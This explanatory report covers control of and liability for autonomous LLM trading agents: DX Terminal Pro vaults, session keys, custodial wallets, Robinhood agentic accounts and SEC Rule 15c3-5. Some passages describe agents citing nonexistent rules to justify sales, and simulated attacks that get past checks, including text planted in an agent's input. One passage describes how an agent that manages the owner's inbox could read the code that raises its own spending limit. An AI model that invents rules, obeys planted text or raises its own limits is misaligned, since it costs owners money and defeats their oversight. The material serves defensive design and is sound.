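# Who can shut down an autonomous financial agent, and who answers for its losses: owners and platform administrators

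## The agent, its owner and the platform

An autonomous financial agent is software that chooses and carries out trades or payments with real money without a person approving each one. Most agents now run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The agent takes instructions in ordinary words, looks up prices and news, and sends orders. Its owner is the person or firm that provides the money and sets the instructions. The agent's mandate is what the owner has authorised it to do, including the limits.

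An agent has to act through somebody's system, which may be a brokerage, a bank or card network, or a vault (a program on a blockchain that holds funds and enforces who may do what with them). The platform administrator runs the system and holds powers over all the agents on it. When an agent does something its owner did not want, the owner and the administrator each have some means of stopping it, but often neither has all of them. The software has no money of its own, so a person or a firm has to bear the loss.

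Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, lists "trade execution agents" among the types of agent that its member firms are exploring. These agents analyse market conditions, generate strategies and execute transactions, "with varying levels of human oversight". Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, distinguishes four levels of delegation: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. A trading agent at the lowest level fetches market data, and one at the highest executes trades and adapts by itself. Only the highest level is autonomous in the sense used here. Some brokers let the customer switch off the approval step, so a change of setting can make the same software autonomous.

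Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, counts agents as the third generation of financial automation, after fixed algorithms and machine-learning systems. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, explain that a classical trading program executes predetermined strategies based on fixed rules, while an agent adapts its strategy as the market changes, within objectives that people set. This difference matters for blame because somebody wrote the fixed rule, and anybody with the code can read it afterwards and run it again. An agent turns an instruction into trades through an interpretation that nobody wrote down. Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, reports on public contests in which leading models traded real money. Most lost money, and they made very different decisions from the same instructions. Barton, Constantakis and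 colleagues (2026), in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, tested agents for DX Terminal Pro, a three-week on-chain trading event, and found that the agents cited nonexistent rules in 57% of sell decisions. Rewording the prompt reduced that to 3%.

Handing an account to a human manager is also an old practice, and the law makes clear who is responsible. A licensed person made the decision, that person's employer had a duty to supervise, and a regulator can fine either of them. A human manager also has common sense, whereas Ruppert notes that AI agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees, so an instruction that any colleague would understand may need to be spelled out for an agent.

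### How many people use them

The best figures come from Robinhood, an American broker with roughly 29 million customers. In late May 2026 it let customers connect their own agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which agents use outside data and services. The Information reported more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July. By 29 September, according to Robinhood (2026), over 150,000 customers had opened one. 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's results call on 27 October, puts the assets in these accounts at more than 250 million dollars. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the nearly 400 billion dollars on the platform and around 1,700 dollars a customer, so people are trying agents out with money they can probably afford to lose.

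It is harder to tell how much the agents trade. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, writes that agents are "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. Robinhood says that agents use its tools that often, and a tool use can be just a price check. Thirty million uses a day is about 200 per customer, so the great majority are presumably look-ups. A Robinhood executive told The Information in July that some customers seemed to use their agents mostly for research.

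Those early users had to set up an outside agent themselves. In September Robinhood announced agents inside its own app, which customers can use without technical skill, and it had launched them by the October call. Roberts reports that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect agents, and Adoni adds IG Group and ThinkMarkets.

Fewer agents trade real money autonomously on blockchains than the totals suggest. Owners put 4,984 ETH (Ethereum's currency) into 3,505 vaults on DX Terminal Pro, according to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026). A later platform from the same designers had run between 500 and 599 agents by mid-August, but mostly with pretend money, and only 6 of its 19 users had traded real funds. Users of Virtuals Protocol, a service for launching agents, had launched over 17,000 by September 2025. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) reports that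 most of these agents make basic connections to outside services and do not execute anything autonomously.

Han names Visa and Mastercard among the firms deploying systems that let agents initiate purchases. Robinhood's agents can trade and make credit card purchases.

### The other parties

The agent developer built the agent by writing its standing prompts, connecting its tools and choosing the checks that an order must pass before it is sent. The model provider supplies the agent's language model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for the agents in Robinhood's app. The distinction matters because a provider can change the model in a working agent without any action by the developer or the owner. Using credit data, Han shows that a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by only 0.0092, which was enough to carry it across the lender's threshold. A similarly small change could reverse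 the decision of an agent that buys or sells at a threshold.

One party often has several roles. A hobbyist who writes an agent and connects it to a broker is both owner and developer. The group behind DX Terminal Pro built the agents and also ran the system they traded on. Robinhood's role has changed. In August a spokesperson told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible for how the agents are built" and for whatever the agents do. That was a fair description of customers who brought their own agents. Six weeks later the company announced an agent that it supplies itself, for which the customer provides only a name, a choice of model and some instructions.

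An agent can also affect people who never agreed to deal with one. The counterparty, whoever takes the other side of a trade or receives a payment, normally expects to keep the proceeds. Other users of the market can suffer if many agents make the same mistake at once. In the tests before DX Terminal Pro, agents saw a token's price crash when the game eliminated it, missed that its holders were due compensation, and sent 4,938 sell orders in three hours. Brokers may be building up a similar exposure. Adoni found that of ten major brokers and platforms with agent connections, nine allow Claude.

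### Four powers

Talk of "controlling" an agent runs together four powers, which different parties may hold.

**Instructing** the agent means setting or changing its mandate. An owner can do this in words, but a prompt-level instruction works only if the model follows it. Code outside the model enforces a hard limit, so nothing the model produces can exceed it. The two may look alike on a screen. In DX Terminal Pro, a slider for trade size only influenced the model, while a separate maximum blocked any order above it.

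**Moving the funds** means withdrawing them or sending them elsewhere. A trading agent usually can't do this and instead holds an operator key, a credential that lets it submit trades but not withdraw funds. This guards against theft but not against bad trades, since the agent can still swap the whole balance for a token that becomes worthless.

People use "kill switch" for any of several ways to stop an agent. A pause prevents new actions but leaves existing positions open, so the owner can keep losing money on them in a crash. Revocation withdraws the agent's credential or permission. Liquidation sells the agent's holdings for cash.

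**Reversing** means cancelling a trade or payment after the agent has carried it out. This is the hardest of the four because it changes another person's account. To undo a purchase, for example, somebody must take the money back from the seller. Reversing is also separate from compensation, since a broker may refund a customer's loss without cancelling the trade.

### Custody, smart contracts and finality

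Who has which power depends first on custody, meaning who holds an asset and can transfer it. A broker holds its customers' shares, so every order and withdrawal goes through the broker, which can refuse it. Money in a bank is a debt the bank owes the depositor, and the bank likewise carries out each transfer. A credit card issuer pays the merchant with its own money and bills the customer later.

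A blockchain does not need such a firm. It is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and anyone who knows the private key to an address, in effect a very long password, can move what the ledger records there. A smart contract is a program stored on that ledger. It can hold funds, and it releases them only when the conditions in its code are met. Vaults are smart contracts, and the people who wrote one cannot freeze or override it later unless they built in a way to do so, such as an administrator's key that pauses the contract or replaces its code. Many contracts have one. Whether an administrator can stop a given vault therefore depends on its code, regardless of any promise on its website.

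How long a transaction can be reversed also matters. Settlement is the step that completes a trade, when the asset and the money change hands. Finality is the point after which the system's rules no longer allow anyone to undo it. On a blockchain both usually happen within seconds or minutes, and Barton and colleagues list irreversible settlement among the conditions that simulated tests of agents leave out. An American share trade settles on the next business day, but it binds both sides from the moment of execution, so a customer who regrets a purchase has to sell at the market price. Card payments are easier to reverse. The merchant has the money within days, but for weeks or months afterwards the cardholder can dispute the charge and the issuer can take the money back under the card network's rules. A bank wire is much harder to reverse, because once the recipient has the money, getting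 it back usually takes the recipient's consent or a court.

The usual division looks like this:

| Power | On-chain vault | Broker | Card or bank payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing the agent | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Moving the funds | Owner withdraws; the agent can only trade | Owner asks and the broker transfers; the agent normally only trades | Owner or agent orders; the bank or card issuer pays |
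| Stopping the agent | Owner; also the administrator, if the code allows it | Owner, by disconnecting it; broker, by blocking orders or the account | Owner, by cancelling the card or permission; bank, issuer or network, by declining |
| Reversing what it did | Normally nobody | Not the owner; the exchange or broker in narrow cases | Card issuer, through a dispute; bank transfers only sometimes |

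The owner appears in every column of the first three rows but not in the last row. The owner's instructions and stops can affect only actions the agent has not yet taken, and the agent can take many while the owner is away from the screen.

### One night with 10,000 dollars

Suppose an owner puts 10,000 dollars into a brokerage account for an agent. Before going to bed, the owner tells it to buy 500 dollars of a certain stock if the price drops 5 per cent. (When Robinhood announced standing instructions for its agents, it suggested a similar overnight strategy that looks for opportunities "while you sleep".) The agent checks the price every ten minutes. At one in the morning the stock is down 5 per cent, and the agent buys. At ten past one the stock is still down 5 per cent, and the agent buys again because it takes the instruction to apply afresh at each check. By ten past four it has bought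 twenty times and the cash is gone. The owner wakes at eight to find shares worth 8,200 dollars.

At the same rate of loss, a single purchase would have cost the owner about 90 dollars. The misreading caused the other 1,710 dollars of the loss. Nobody stole anything, and every order looked valid. A hard limit of 500 dollars per trade would have let all twenty orders through, but a limit of 500 dollars for the whole night would have blocked the second order.

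The owner had the power to stop the agent but was asleep. The broker also had a chance to stop it, because its computers received twenty identical orders from one small account. The developer could have built the agent to ask before repeating a purchase. The model provider supplied the model that misread the sentence, but had no control over the account. The sellers had no way of knowing that anything was wrong.

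Which of them should have stopped it and who pays the 1,710 dollars are two further questions. Roberts reports that it is unclear who would be legally liable when agent-based trading goes wrong. Robinhood likens acting on its agents to acting on something the customer got from the internet or a friend, although a friend does not usually place the order.

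## Who can do what in on-chain vaults and agent wallets

On-chain vaults show the division of control unusually clearly because the vault's code fixes who may call which function. The best-documented example with real money is DX Terminal Pro, a three-week trading event in early 2026. The research group DXRG built and ran it on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched, and Barton and colleagues at DXRG later published a detailed account.

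Each of the 3,505 vaults had its own agent, and every agent ran on the same version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. DXRG's software called the model 12 to 15 times an hour for each vault, and each time the model had to buy, sell or record an observation. The agents traded 12 memecoins, tokens whose prices depend almost entirely on attention. They traded through Uniswap, an exchange that consists of smart contracts, and every swap cost 2.3% in fees.

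### What an owner could do

An owner could deposit ETH and withdraw any ETH the agent had not spent on tokens. The owner could also change the agent's settings and written strategies, pause it, close the vault, or trigger an emergency liquidation. Owners could not make ordinary trades themselves. To sell a particular token, an owner had to write an instruction and wait for the agent to follow it.

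In a press release a few days into the event, DXRG (2026) said that owners "cannot intervene in trades" or manually access their vaults, but can withdraw their capital at any time. The withdrawal claim was true of ETH but not of tokens. If a vault worth 1 ETH held 0.8 ETH of that in tokens, the owner could withdraw 0.2 ETH immediately, but had to wait for the agent or a liquidation to sell the tokens before withdrawing the rest.

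Owners changed their settings by sending transactions to the vault, so the blockchain kept a dated record of every mandate. skills.sh's *DX Terminal Pro*, DXRG's list of commands for doing this without the website, includes commands for depositing, withdrawing, changing settings, and adding or disabling a strategy, but none for pausing or liquidating. An owner with only these commands could still stop most buying by withdrawing all the ETH, although every sale would give the agent more to spend. The owner could not stop trading by setting the maximum trade size to zero, because the vault's minimum for that setting is 5%.

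### What the operator key could do

DXRG followed the principle of least privilege, giving the operator key only the permissions its task required. The key could call only the vault function that swaps tokens on Uniswap. It could not withdraw funds, change settings or strategies, transfer ownership of the vault, or call any other contract.

Each of these exclusions blocks a way to steal. If a stolen key could transfer ownership, the thief could take over the vault and withdraw from it. If the key could call any contract, the thief could authorise another program to collect the vault's tokens. Even a key that can only swap tokens is dangerous if it can swap for any token, because a thief can issue a worthless one and make the vault buy it. DXRG therefore limited the agents to a list of approved token pairs.

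Trades made with the key could still lose money quickly. If an agent with no effective cap on trade size swapped its whole balance back and forth 15 times in an hour, fees alone would consume about 30% of the vault, even if prices didn't move. DXRG told the agents to wait about 40 minutes before rebuying a token they had just sold, but only in the prompt.

An owner can also undo the separation by accident. DXRG published its command list as an add-on for general AI assistants, so that an owner could ask one to manage the vault. The assistant signs transactions with the owner's private key. ClawHub's *Dx Terminal Pro*, a security review of the add-on, warns that this key is "not a scoped API token" and recommends that the owner explicitly approve every transaction. An owner who skips that step gives a general assistant the power to withdraw the money, a power DXRG deliberately kept from the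 trading agent. The key also controls whatever else the owner keeps at that address.

### Hard limits and prompt-level instructions

An owner's settings worked in two different ways:

| Setting | Range | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum trade size | 5% to 100% of the vault's ETH | Hard limit |
| Maximum slippage | 0.10% to 50% | Hard limit |
| Five sliders: trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style, diversification | 1 to 5 | Text in the prompt |
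| Written strategies | Up to eight, of up to 1,024 characters each | Text in the prompt |

Slippage is the gap between the price when the agent decides to trade and the price it gets. DXRG's software rejected any order that exceeded these two limits, involved an unapproved token pair or needed more than the vault held. DXRG also set its own limits. For example, an agent could spend at most 0.01 ETH at a time on a newly launched token. That cap rose by 0.01 ETH every five minutes and disappeared after 50 minutes.

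The owner's settings determined how much protection the hard limits gave. With both limits at their maximum, an agent could spend all the vault's ETH in one trade and accept tokens worth half of what it expected. Even the tightest trade-size limit, 5%, applied to each trade separately. Fourteen purchases in a row would spend just over half of the ETH, and the agent had 12 to 15 turns an hour. The same weakness emptied the account in the overnight example.

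A limit that the vault contract enforces binds everyone who holds the operator key, including DXRG and anyone who steals the key from it. If only DXRG's servers enforce the limit, it still binds the model, but not somebody who bypasses the servers. The vault stored the owner's two figures, but Barton and colleagues call them "backend" constraints and describe checks that ran on DXRG's side before it submitted an order. They leave unclear how many of those checks the vault contract repeated.

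DXRG's software put everything else into the prompt, combining the sliders and strategies into text that ranked hard constraints first, followed by high-priority strategies, medium-priority strategies, sliders, and low-priority suggestions. In tests before launch, the model misread this text in ways that an owner could hardly have foreseen.

To slow the quieter agents down, DXRG gave the model a minimum share of turns to spend observing at each level of the activity slider. DXRG meant these minimums as soft guidance, but the model treated them as targets. Agents on the highest setting traded in 8.3% of their turns, against 10.7% for agents on the middle setting, so an owner who turned the slider up from the middle setting to the highest would have got less trading. DXRG fixed this by replacing the numbers with comparative language.

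The order of the text in the prompt also mattered. When DXRG moved a sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph to the first without rewording it, the share of reasoning records that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. In another version, guidance on how often to trade came before the statement that a high-priority strategy could override it. The pacing guidance still accounted for 68.6% of the decisions not to trade, so an owner could have marked a strategy as high priority and the agent might still not have traded.

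Agents also cited nonexistent rules when they sold, such as "Rule A" and "Hierarchy rule #2". The prompt's legal tone seems to have encouraged this, and agents seem to have treated their own past decisions as precedents. DXRG rewrote the prompt repeatedly, removing the law-like wording, telling the model that earlier decisions were only context, and forbidding it to make up thresholds or named rules. These changes cut the share of sell decisions citing such rules from 57% to 3%, but did not eliminate the problem. Both figures come from test agents before launch, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the decisions. The rule an agent cites may not be what caused the sale.

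The sliders worked as intended once the event began. Agents on the lowest activity setting traded in 2.8% of their turns and agents on the highest in 16.8%. The trade size slider moved the typical purchase from about 2% of the available ETH to about 95%. These are averages over thousands of vaults, though, and a prompt-level instruction that is reliable on average can still fail in an owner's one vault at a critical moment.

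Barton and colleagues also report that 99.9% of valid transactions settled. This figure excludes orders that the checks rejected, and a sale based on an invented rule counts as a success if it went through. The figure therefore mostly measures DXRG's engineering rather than whether agents did what their owners wanted. A separate internal test better shows where reliability comes from. A newer Claude model raised the share of correctly constructed swaps from 87% to 96%, and adding DXRG's style of prompting and checking raised it to 99.9%.

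Checks that run inside the software operating the agent can miss attacks. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) compared three designs on 36 simulated attacks. An agent that could execute orders directly let all 36 through, and a design with checks in the agent's own software let 20 through. Those checks caught excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired mandates and missing approvals. They missed attacks that changed the recipient or payment route after the check, reused an old approval, relied on an outdated policy, or overrode the policy with text planted in the agent's input. The third design used an independent program that approved one exact order at a time, with an approval that expired and worked only once, and it stopped all 36 attacks. All three designs accepted the eight legitimate orders.

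The test used no live model, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score is expected when the design makes the check mandatory. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how often real attacks succeed, but it does show which kinds of attack get past a check that runs alongside the agent.

Ordinary bugs raise the same problem. Mavrou reports in *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep* that two agents spent 11 days asking each other for clarification and ran up more than $47,000 in charges. Rodrigo Coelho, chief executive of Edge & Node, which investigated the incident, told Mavrou that relying on an application to enforce its own limits means betting that the bug behind the spending won't also break the budget counter.

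### Did clear instructions make money?

On DX Terminal Pro, owners who specified exit conditions or changes to particular settings ended in profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or to pick winners. Profit here means the vault finished worth more, after fees, than the owner had put in. Of the 87 owners who used only the sliders and strategy form and never the chat, 41% ended in profit, the highest rate of any active group.

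A clear instruction such as "sell if it falls 20%" might help because, unlike "outperform", it gives the model a condition to check. But the instructions were not assigned at random, and people who decide on an exit before they buy are probably more experienced traders. They may also have picked better settings or watched their vaults more closely, which would raise their profits even if the agents had ignored the instructions. The group of 87 is also small (41% of it is only about 36 people), and the best of several groups usually looks better than it really is.

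Barton and colleagues also found that vaults with mostly Chinese strategies were more often profitable than vaults with mostly English ones. Qwen3, a Chinese model, may handle Chinese instructions better. But the two groups of owners also differed in how active they were and how specific their strategies were, so the language itself may have made no difference.

To find out whether good instructions make owners money, DXRG would have to give specific instructions to some vaults and vague ones to others at random. It came closer to such a test with its own prompts before launch, when it replayed 3,000 recorded situations under different wordings and compared the agents' choices. The evidence that wording changes what agents do is therefore much stronger than the evidence that good instructions make owners money.

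Whether or not they increase profit, concrete instructions also make it easier for an owner to show that the agent disobeyed. An owner who wrote "sell if it falls 20%" can point to the moment when the agent should have sold, which is hard to do with an instruction like "outperform". Some mandates contradict themselves, such as a strategy of holding forever combined with a slider set to short holding periods. Barton and colleagues class these contradictions as failures of the mandate rather than of the model, and suggest that the software should flag them before the agent starts trading.

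### What the owner still needed from DXRG

Barton and colleagues do not mention any power for DXRG to upgrade the vault contracts, pause every vault at once or replace the operator key, but their subject is reliability, so the omission is weak evidence that DXRG had no such powers. Some other vault systems publish these powers. Euler's *Pause and upgrade* describes upgrades that take effect only after a delay, during which designated parties can veto them, and Upshift's *Risk & Security Model* describes an administrator's power to pause instantly. The power to upgrade is the first to look for, because whoever can replace a vault's code can change all its other permissions. Gong and colleagues argue that firms should control upgrade and revocation keys as strictly as the power to make transactions. They add that a delay or a requirement for several signatures proves only that the right keys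 approved a change, and a bad change can pass both.

DXRG had a great deal of influence over the agents, though the contract gave it no special power. It chose and ran the model, wrote the prompt, supplied the market data, and checked and sent the orders. It revised the prompt 24 times in the three weeks before launch. It then kept the prompt and model fixed for all 21 days, but it did so to avoid confounding the experiment. If it had moved one sentence of the prompt halfway through, thousands of agents might have started to trade differently without any change to their owners' on-chain settings.

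DXRG also set the market's rules. Before the launch, DXRG (2026) announced that the event would regularly eliminate the token with the lowest market value and use the money in that token's trading pool to buy the leading token. Owners and agents could not keep a token in the game by refusing to sell it.

Suppose that DXRG's servers had failed while a vault held 0.2 ETH and tokens worth 0.8 ETH. The owner could still have withdrawn the 0.2 ETH by signing a withdrawal and sending it straight to Base. The owner could also have recorded a new strategy in the vault, such as an instruction to sell everything, but no software would have read it. With the model offline, the agent would have stopped both buying and selling, even if the tokens were falling in value. Whether the emergency liquidation would have worked depends on whether an owner could trigger it without DXRG's website or servers, and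 the published commands include no way to do so.

A partial failure could be worse, because if the model keeps running on wrong prices, the agent keeps trading and the owner has to notice the problem. Anyone can look up a vault's balances and swaps on the blockchain, but skills.sh directs owners to DXRG's own service for the agent's reasoning. Owners therefore rely on one company to learn why the agent is spending their ETH, even though they have every legal and technical right to the ETH in the vault.

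### Separate keys on TON

TON, a blockchain with close ties to the messaging app Telegram, has a wallet design in which owners depend less on a company and trust the agent more. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* explains that the agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The owner then creates a new wallet contract from an ordinary TON wallet and registers the agent's public key as the contract's operator key, which lets the agent sign transactions from the new wallet. The owner can withdraw the money at any time, replace the operator key, or revoke the agent's access by setting the key to zero.

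The owner can run the agent anywhere and doesn't need a trading platform. But an agent with an active key controls everything in its wallet and can send the money to a stranger, which a DX Terminal Pro agent could not do. The agent cannot reach the owner's main wallet, so losses are limited to what the owner deposits, and TON advises owners to deposit only what they are prepared to risk. The contracts had not been audited when TON published them as a developer preview, and TON recommends experimenting on a test network.

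Setting the key to zero requires the owner to notice the problem, reach a wallet and send a transaction, so it doesn't help while the owner is asleep.

### Keys that expire

A session key is a credential that expires, so an agent loses its access on time even if the owner is asleep. The owner creates the key for a particular job and registers it with a contract, along with an end time and a list of what it may do. Whenever the agent tries to act, the contract checks the signature, the time and the permissions. After the end time, it rejects everything the agent sends unless the owner renews the permission.

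Grim Labs' *MindVault* (2026) proposes a vault for trading agents. The contract restricts an agent to approved tokens and a daily amount, and the agent's permissions expire automatically. Grim Labs says the design prevents even a compromised agent from exceeding its constraints, but this holds only if the contract has no bugs and the owner set sensible limits.

Expiry can also apply to a single payment. USDC, a digital token worth one dollar, supports payment authorisations that specify the payer, the recipient, the amount and the period in which they are valid. Each one includes a number that the payer can use only once. A thief who copied an authorisation could not change the recipient or use it twice. Gong and colleagues found 1,193 completed payments of this kind among 1,700 recent transactions on Base that they linked to x402, a protocol with which software pays for web services. The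 median payment was ten cents.

DX Terminal Pro's strategies could also expire, but the agent kept its permission to trade. Once an owner's order never to buy a certain token expired, the agent could buy it.

An agent cannot sell after its session key expires, so if it was waiting to sell a falling token at a certain price, the owner is left with the token. A short session reduces the damage a faulty agent can do but makes a sound one more likely to lose access at a bad moment. A contract could in principle let an expired key sell but not buy, which would suit most owners better.

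### Wallets where a company signs

In other designs, a company holds the key and signs the agent's transactions. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* describes wallets whose private key stays in Coinbase's systems, where the agent never sees it. When those systems sign a transaction the agent has requested, they can apply limits, including a maximum per transaction and per session. They also screen transactions automatically for compliance. Coinbase's *Policy Engine* lets developers write further rules that accept or reject a request according to its destination, value or network. Erik Reppel, who heads engineering for Coinbase's developer platform, told Mavrou that developers can also set rate limits, which cap how often an agent acts. A rate limit of one purchase a night would have stopped the repeated orders in the overnight example, however the model interpreted the instruction.

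An agent's powers depend on which Coinbase product its owner picks. According to Coinbase, an agent using one set of tools can pay only for x402 services. It cannot send money to an arbitrary address, add funds or change its spending limits, which only the user can set. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI*, which works through typed commands, also lets an agent send money and trade tokens. An owner who knows only that an agent has "a Coinbase wallet with spending limits" therefore does not know whether it can send money to any address. A session limit also provides little protection if the agent can start a new session.

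Competing wallets differ mainly in who can raise a limit, and how. Cobo's *Spend limits* describes limits that are fixed when the owner activates an agreement with the agent, which Cobo calls a pact. The agent cannot persuade the owner to make a quick increase partway through. MetaMask's *Architecture* describes a limit on how much can leave the wallet in any 24 hours. If MetaMask's security scan flags a transaction, the transaction waits until the owner approves it by phone or email. This is safer, but the agent is not autonomous for that transaction, and a sale may come too late if the owner is asleep.

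*Custom policies*, from USDC issuer Circle, describes caps on each transaction and on daily, weekly and monthly totals. These caps don't restrict which contracts an agent can call, so Circle advises owners to add a list of approved contracts. To change a cap, the owner must enter a one-time code that Circle sends by email. This is a sensible barrier as long as the agent can't read the email. Many people now let an agent manage their inbox, and if the same agent holds the wallet, it can request a higher limit and read the code that approves it.

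## Agent accounts at brokers and the broker's duty to block orders

A broker can always stop an agent by refusing its orders, but it's less clear when the broker must refuse them. Robinhood's customers accept responsibility for whatever their agents do. But American and European rules require certain firms to check orders before they reach an exchange, and those firms can't pass that duty to their customers by contract.

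### Robinhood's agentic accounts

Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May 2026, in a beta version limited to shares (Robinhood, 2026). The customer opens a separate "agentic" account, puts money into it, and connects an outside agent such as Claude or ChatGPT. The agent can trade only in that account, but it can read the account numbers, balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*.

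Finder, a comparison site that earns money from referrals, reports that agents can now trade options and crypto too. It also reports that customers have opened about 200,000 agentic accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion through them. That volume is over six times what the accounts held in October, so at least some customers use their agents for more than research.

Because the agent trades from a separate account, it cannot sell the shares in the customer's main account, however badly it misreads its instructions. The customer also can't lose more than the deposit, as long as the account can't borrow. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a pre-release text for employees testing the company's own agent, provided for accounts that trade on margin (with borrowed money) and warned that losses in them can exceed the original investment.

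Order previews offer weaker protection. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists tools that let an outside agent simulate an order and see any warnings, place an order, or cancel an open one. Nothing in the list requires the agent to simulate an order before placing it. Robinhood says that agents will preview orders "when appropriate", and its help pages warn that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. The preview therefore seems to depend only on the instructions in an outside agent's prompt. According to Finder, Robinhood is adding an approval setting for outside agents, but some customers don't have it yet.

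Robinhood turns the approval setting on by default for the agents it supplies, and customers can change it at any time. An agent that waits for approval isn't much use overnight. If it had sent a request at one in the morning to buy a stock that had dropped 5 per cent, the owner in the earlier example would not have seen it until eight. Customers who want an agent to trade while they sleep have to turn the setting off, so they lose its protection when they are least able to watch the agent.

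Two other controls depend on the customer's attention. Robinhood sends a notification whenever an outside agent trades and shows the account's gains and losses in a live feed. The customer can also disconnect the agent with one tap, which revokes its access but leaves the shares in the account. Under the testers' agreement, disabling Robinhood's own agent stopped new instructions but did not cancel orders Robinhood had already received. Robinhood warns in its public disclosures that AI-driven strategies may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

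Robinhood customers can give an agent a virtual credit card with its own number and set a monthly limit on its total spending. Robinhood's trading agents seem to lack a similar control. Roberts describes a limit on how much the agent can trade "at a time", which would not have stopped twenty purchases of 500 dollars. The only cap on the total is the money in the account, so an owner who wants to risk only 500 dollars overnight should deposit no more than that.

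That mistake is easy to make with one of Robinhood's own sample instructions, which is to buy $100 of an invented stock "every time the price decreases 2% or more in 1 day". An agent could read this as one purchase a day, or as one purchase at every check while the price stays down. On the second reading, an agent that checks more often spends the money faster. The employee testers could schedule tasks as often as every minute, and at that rate the agent in the overnight example would have spent the $10,000 in about twenty minutes instead of three hours.

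### What Robinhood leaves to the customer

Robinhood states in its current disclosures that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. The customer assumes all risk for the orders an agent places, and must monitor the account and make sure the agent is working as intended. Robinhood also disclaims responsibility for losses from an agent's decisions.

This description largely fits an outside agent such as Claude, because Robinhood doesn't run the software and doesn't have to know what the customer asked for. But when Robinhood launched the accounts, it promised that if a trade looked wrong, its support team could review "exactly what you asked the agent to do". The customer may have given that instruction in another company's app, and Robinhood didn't explain in the announcement how it would obtain it.

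The description fits Robinhood's own agents less well. The disclosures on the page advertising them still describe a product for connecting "a third-party AI agent", but in the pre-release agreement Robinhood called its agent a "first-party experience" built on another company's language model. Robinhood said it supplied the tools, the interface and the connection to the account, and logged every prompt, reply and action. It did not accept responsibility for what the model produced, and it excluded liability for investment losses "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law". Those terms applied to employees and may differ for customers.

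If Robinhood keeps similar logs for its customers, it has the information to catch a kind of error that a broker can't see when the customer uses an outside agent. Twenty purchases of the same stock could be a strategy or a mistake, and the orders alone don't show which. But if the customer's instruction was to buy 500 dollars of the stock "if the price drops 5 per cent", even the second purchase looks doubtful. A broker with both the instruction and the orders could compare them automatically and hold the second order until the customer confirms it.

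Robinhood also holds that hosting agents is not financial advice, according to Roberts. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell write on LexBlog that American law has not settled whether it is, or who would count as the adviser. It is also unclear whether the disclaimers would hold up in a dispute.

### Other brokers

ThinkMarkets, which is licensed in several countries, released a connector called Chelsea AI in June. Adoni reports that it lets Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT take over a trader's account. The firm's chief executive, Nauman Anees, says most customers use it for research, but the trading volume it generates has been rising. Adoni adds that brokers' safeguards range from separate accounts to a ban on access to wallets.

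The American broker Webull also lets customers connect their own agents, and Finder reports that those agents can trade futures, which Robinhood's cannot. SoFi takes a more cautious approach with a tool called Composer, which lacks an agent's flexibility but carries out predefined strategies that the customer has already reviewed.

Some brokers use connectors built by other companies. MetaQuotes and Spotware, which together supply most of the independent trading software that brokers use, now offer their own. A small broker may therefore take orders from agents whose models it didn't choose, through software it didn't write, while its regulator still holds it responsible for those orders.

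### The American rule on market access

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. Some brokers had been letting fast-trading clients send orders to exchanges under the broker's identification with few or no checks, so a faulty program could send thousands of orders before anyone noticed. A faulty program did this at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, after the rule was in force.

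The rule applies to brokers with market access, meaning those that can trade on an exchange, or on an alternative trading system that works much like one, because they are members or subscribers. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it requires such a broker to have controls that are reasonably designed to reject:

- orders that would take a customer past a credit limit set in advance
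- orders whose price or size is outside appropriate limits, whether singly or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates
- orders that break a regulation, such as those in a security the customer may not trade.

The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may hand over only the regulatory controls, by written contract, and only to a customer that is itself a registered broker and is better placed to apply them. The broker still keeps overall responsibility. Neither a retail customer nor a model provider can take over any of the controls. The broker must review the system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies.

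The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the rule covers all orders, whether a person enters them or a computer generates them. The broker may use checking software from another company if that company is independent of the customer. A spending limit inside the customer's own agent therefore can't replace the broker's check. The broker must also be able to monitor its controls directly and adjust them in real time, and no one else, including an affiliated company, may adjust them. These answers are the staff's views and do not bind the SEC.

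The rule is compatible with Robinhood's disclaimer because a broker can check an order's size, price and funding without knowing anything about the agent that sent it. Robinhood can truthfully say it doesn't supervise a customer's Claude, but whichever firm sends Claude's orders to the exchange must still check them.

But that firm may not be the customer's broker. Retail brokers often pass orders to another firm for execution, and the SEC's staff say the rule does not apply to a broker that reaches exchanges only through another broker. The firm with market access then sets a credit limit for the retail broker as a whole, not for each customer. It may ask the retail broker for assurances about individual customers, but 10,000 dollars from one account would use up very little of a limit set for a whole brokerage.

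The rule also covers only securities. The SEC's staff say that futures are outside it, and so are cryptocurrencies that are not securities, such as bitcoin. As Robinhood and Webull let agents trade more kinds of asset, more of the agents' orders fall outside the rule. Other requirements may still apply to those orders. In December 2024 the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, reminded firms that their existing obligations cover AI.

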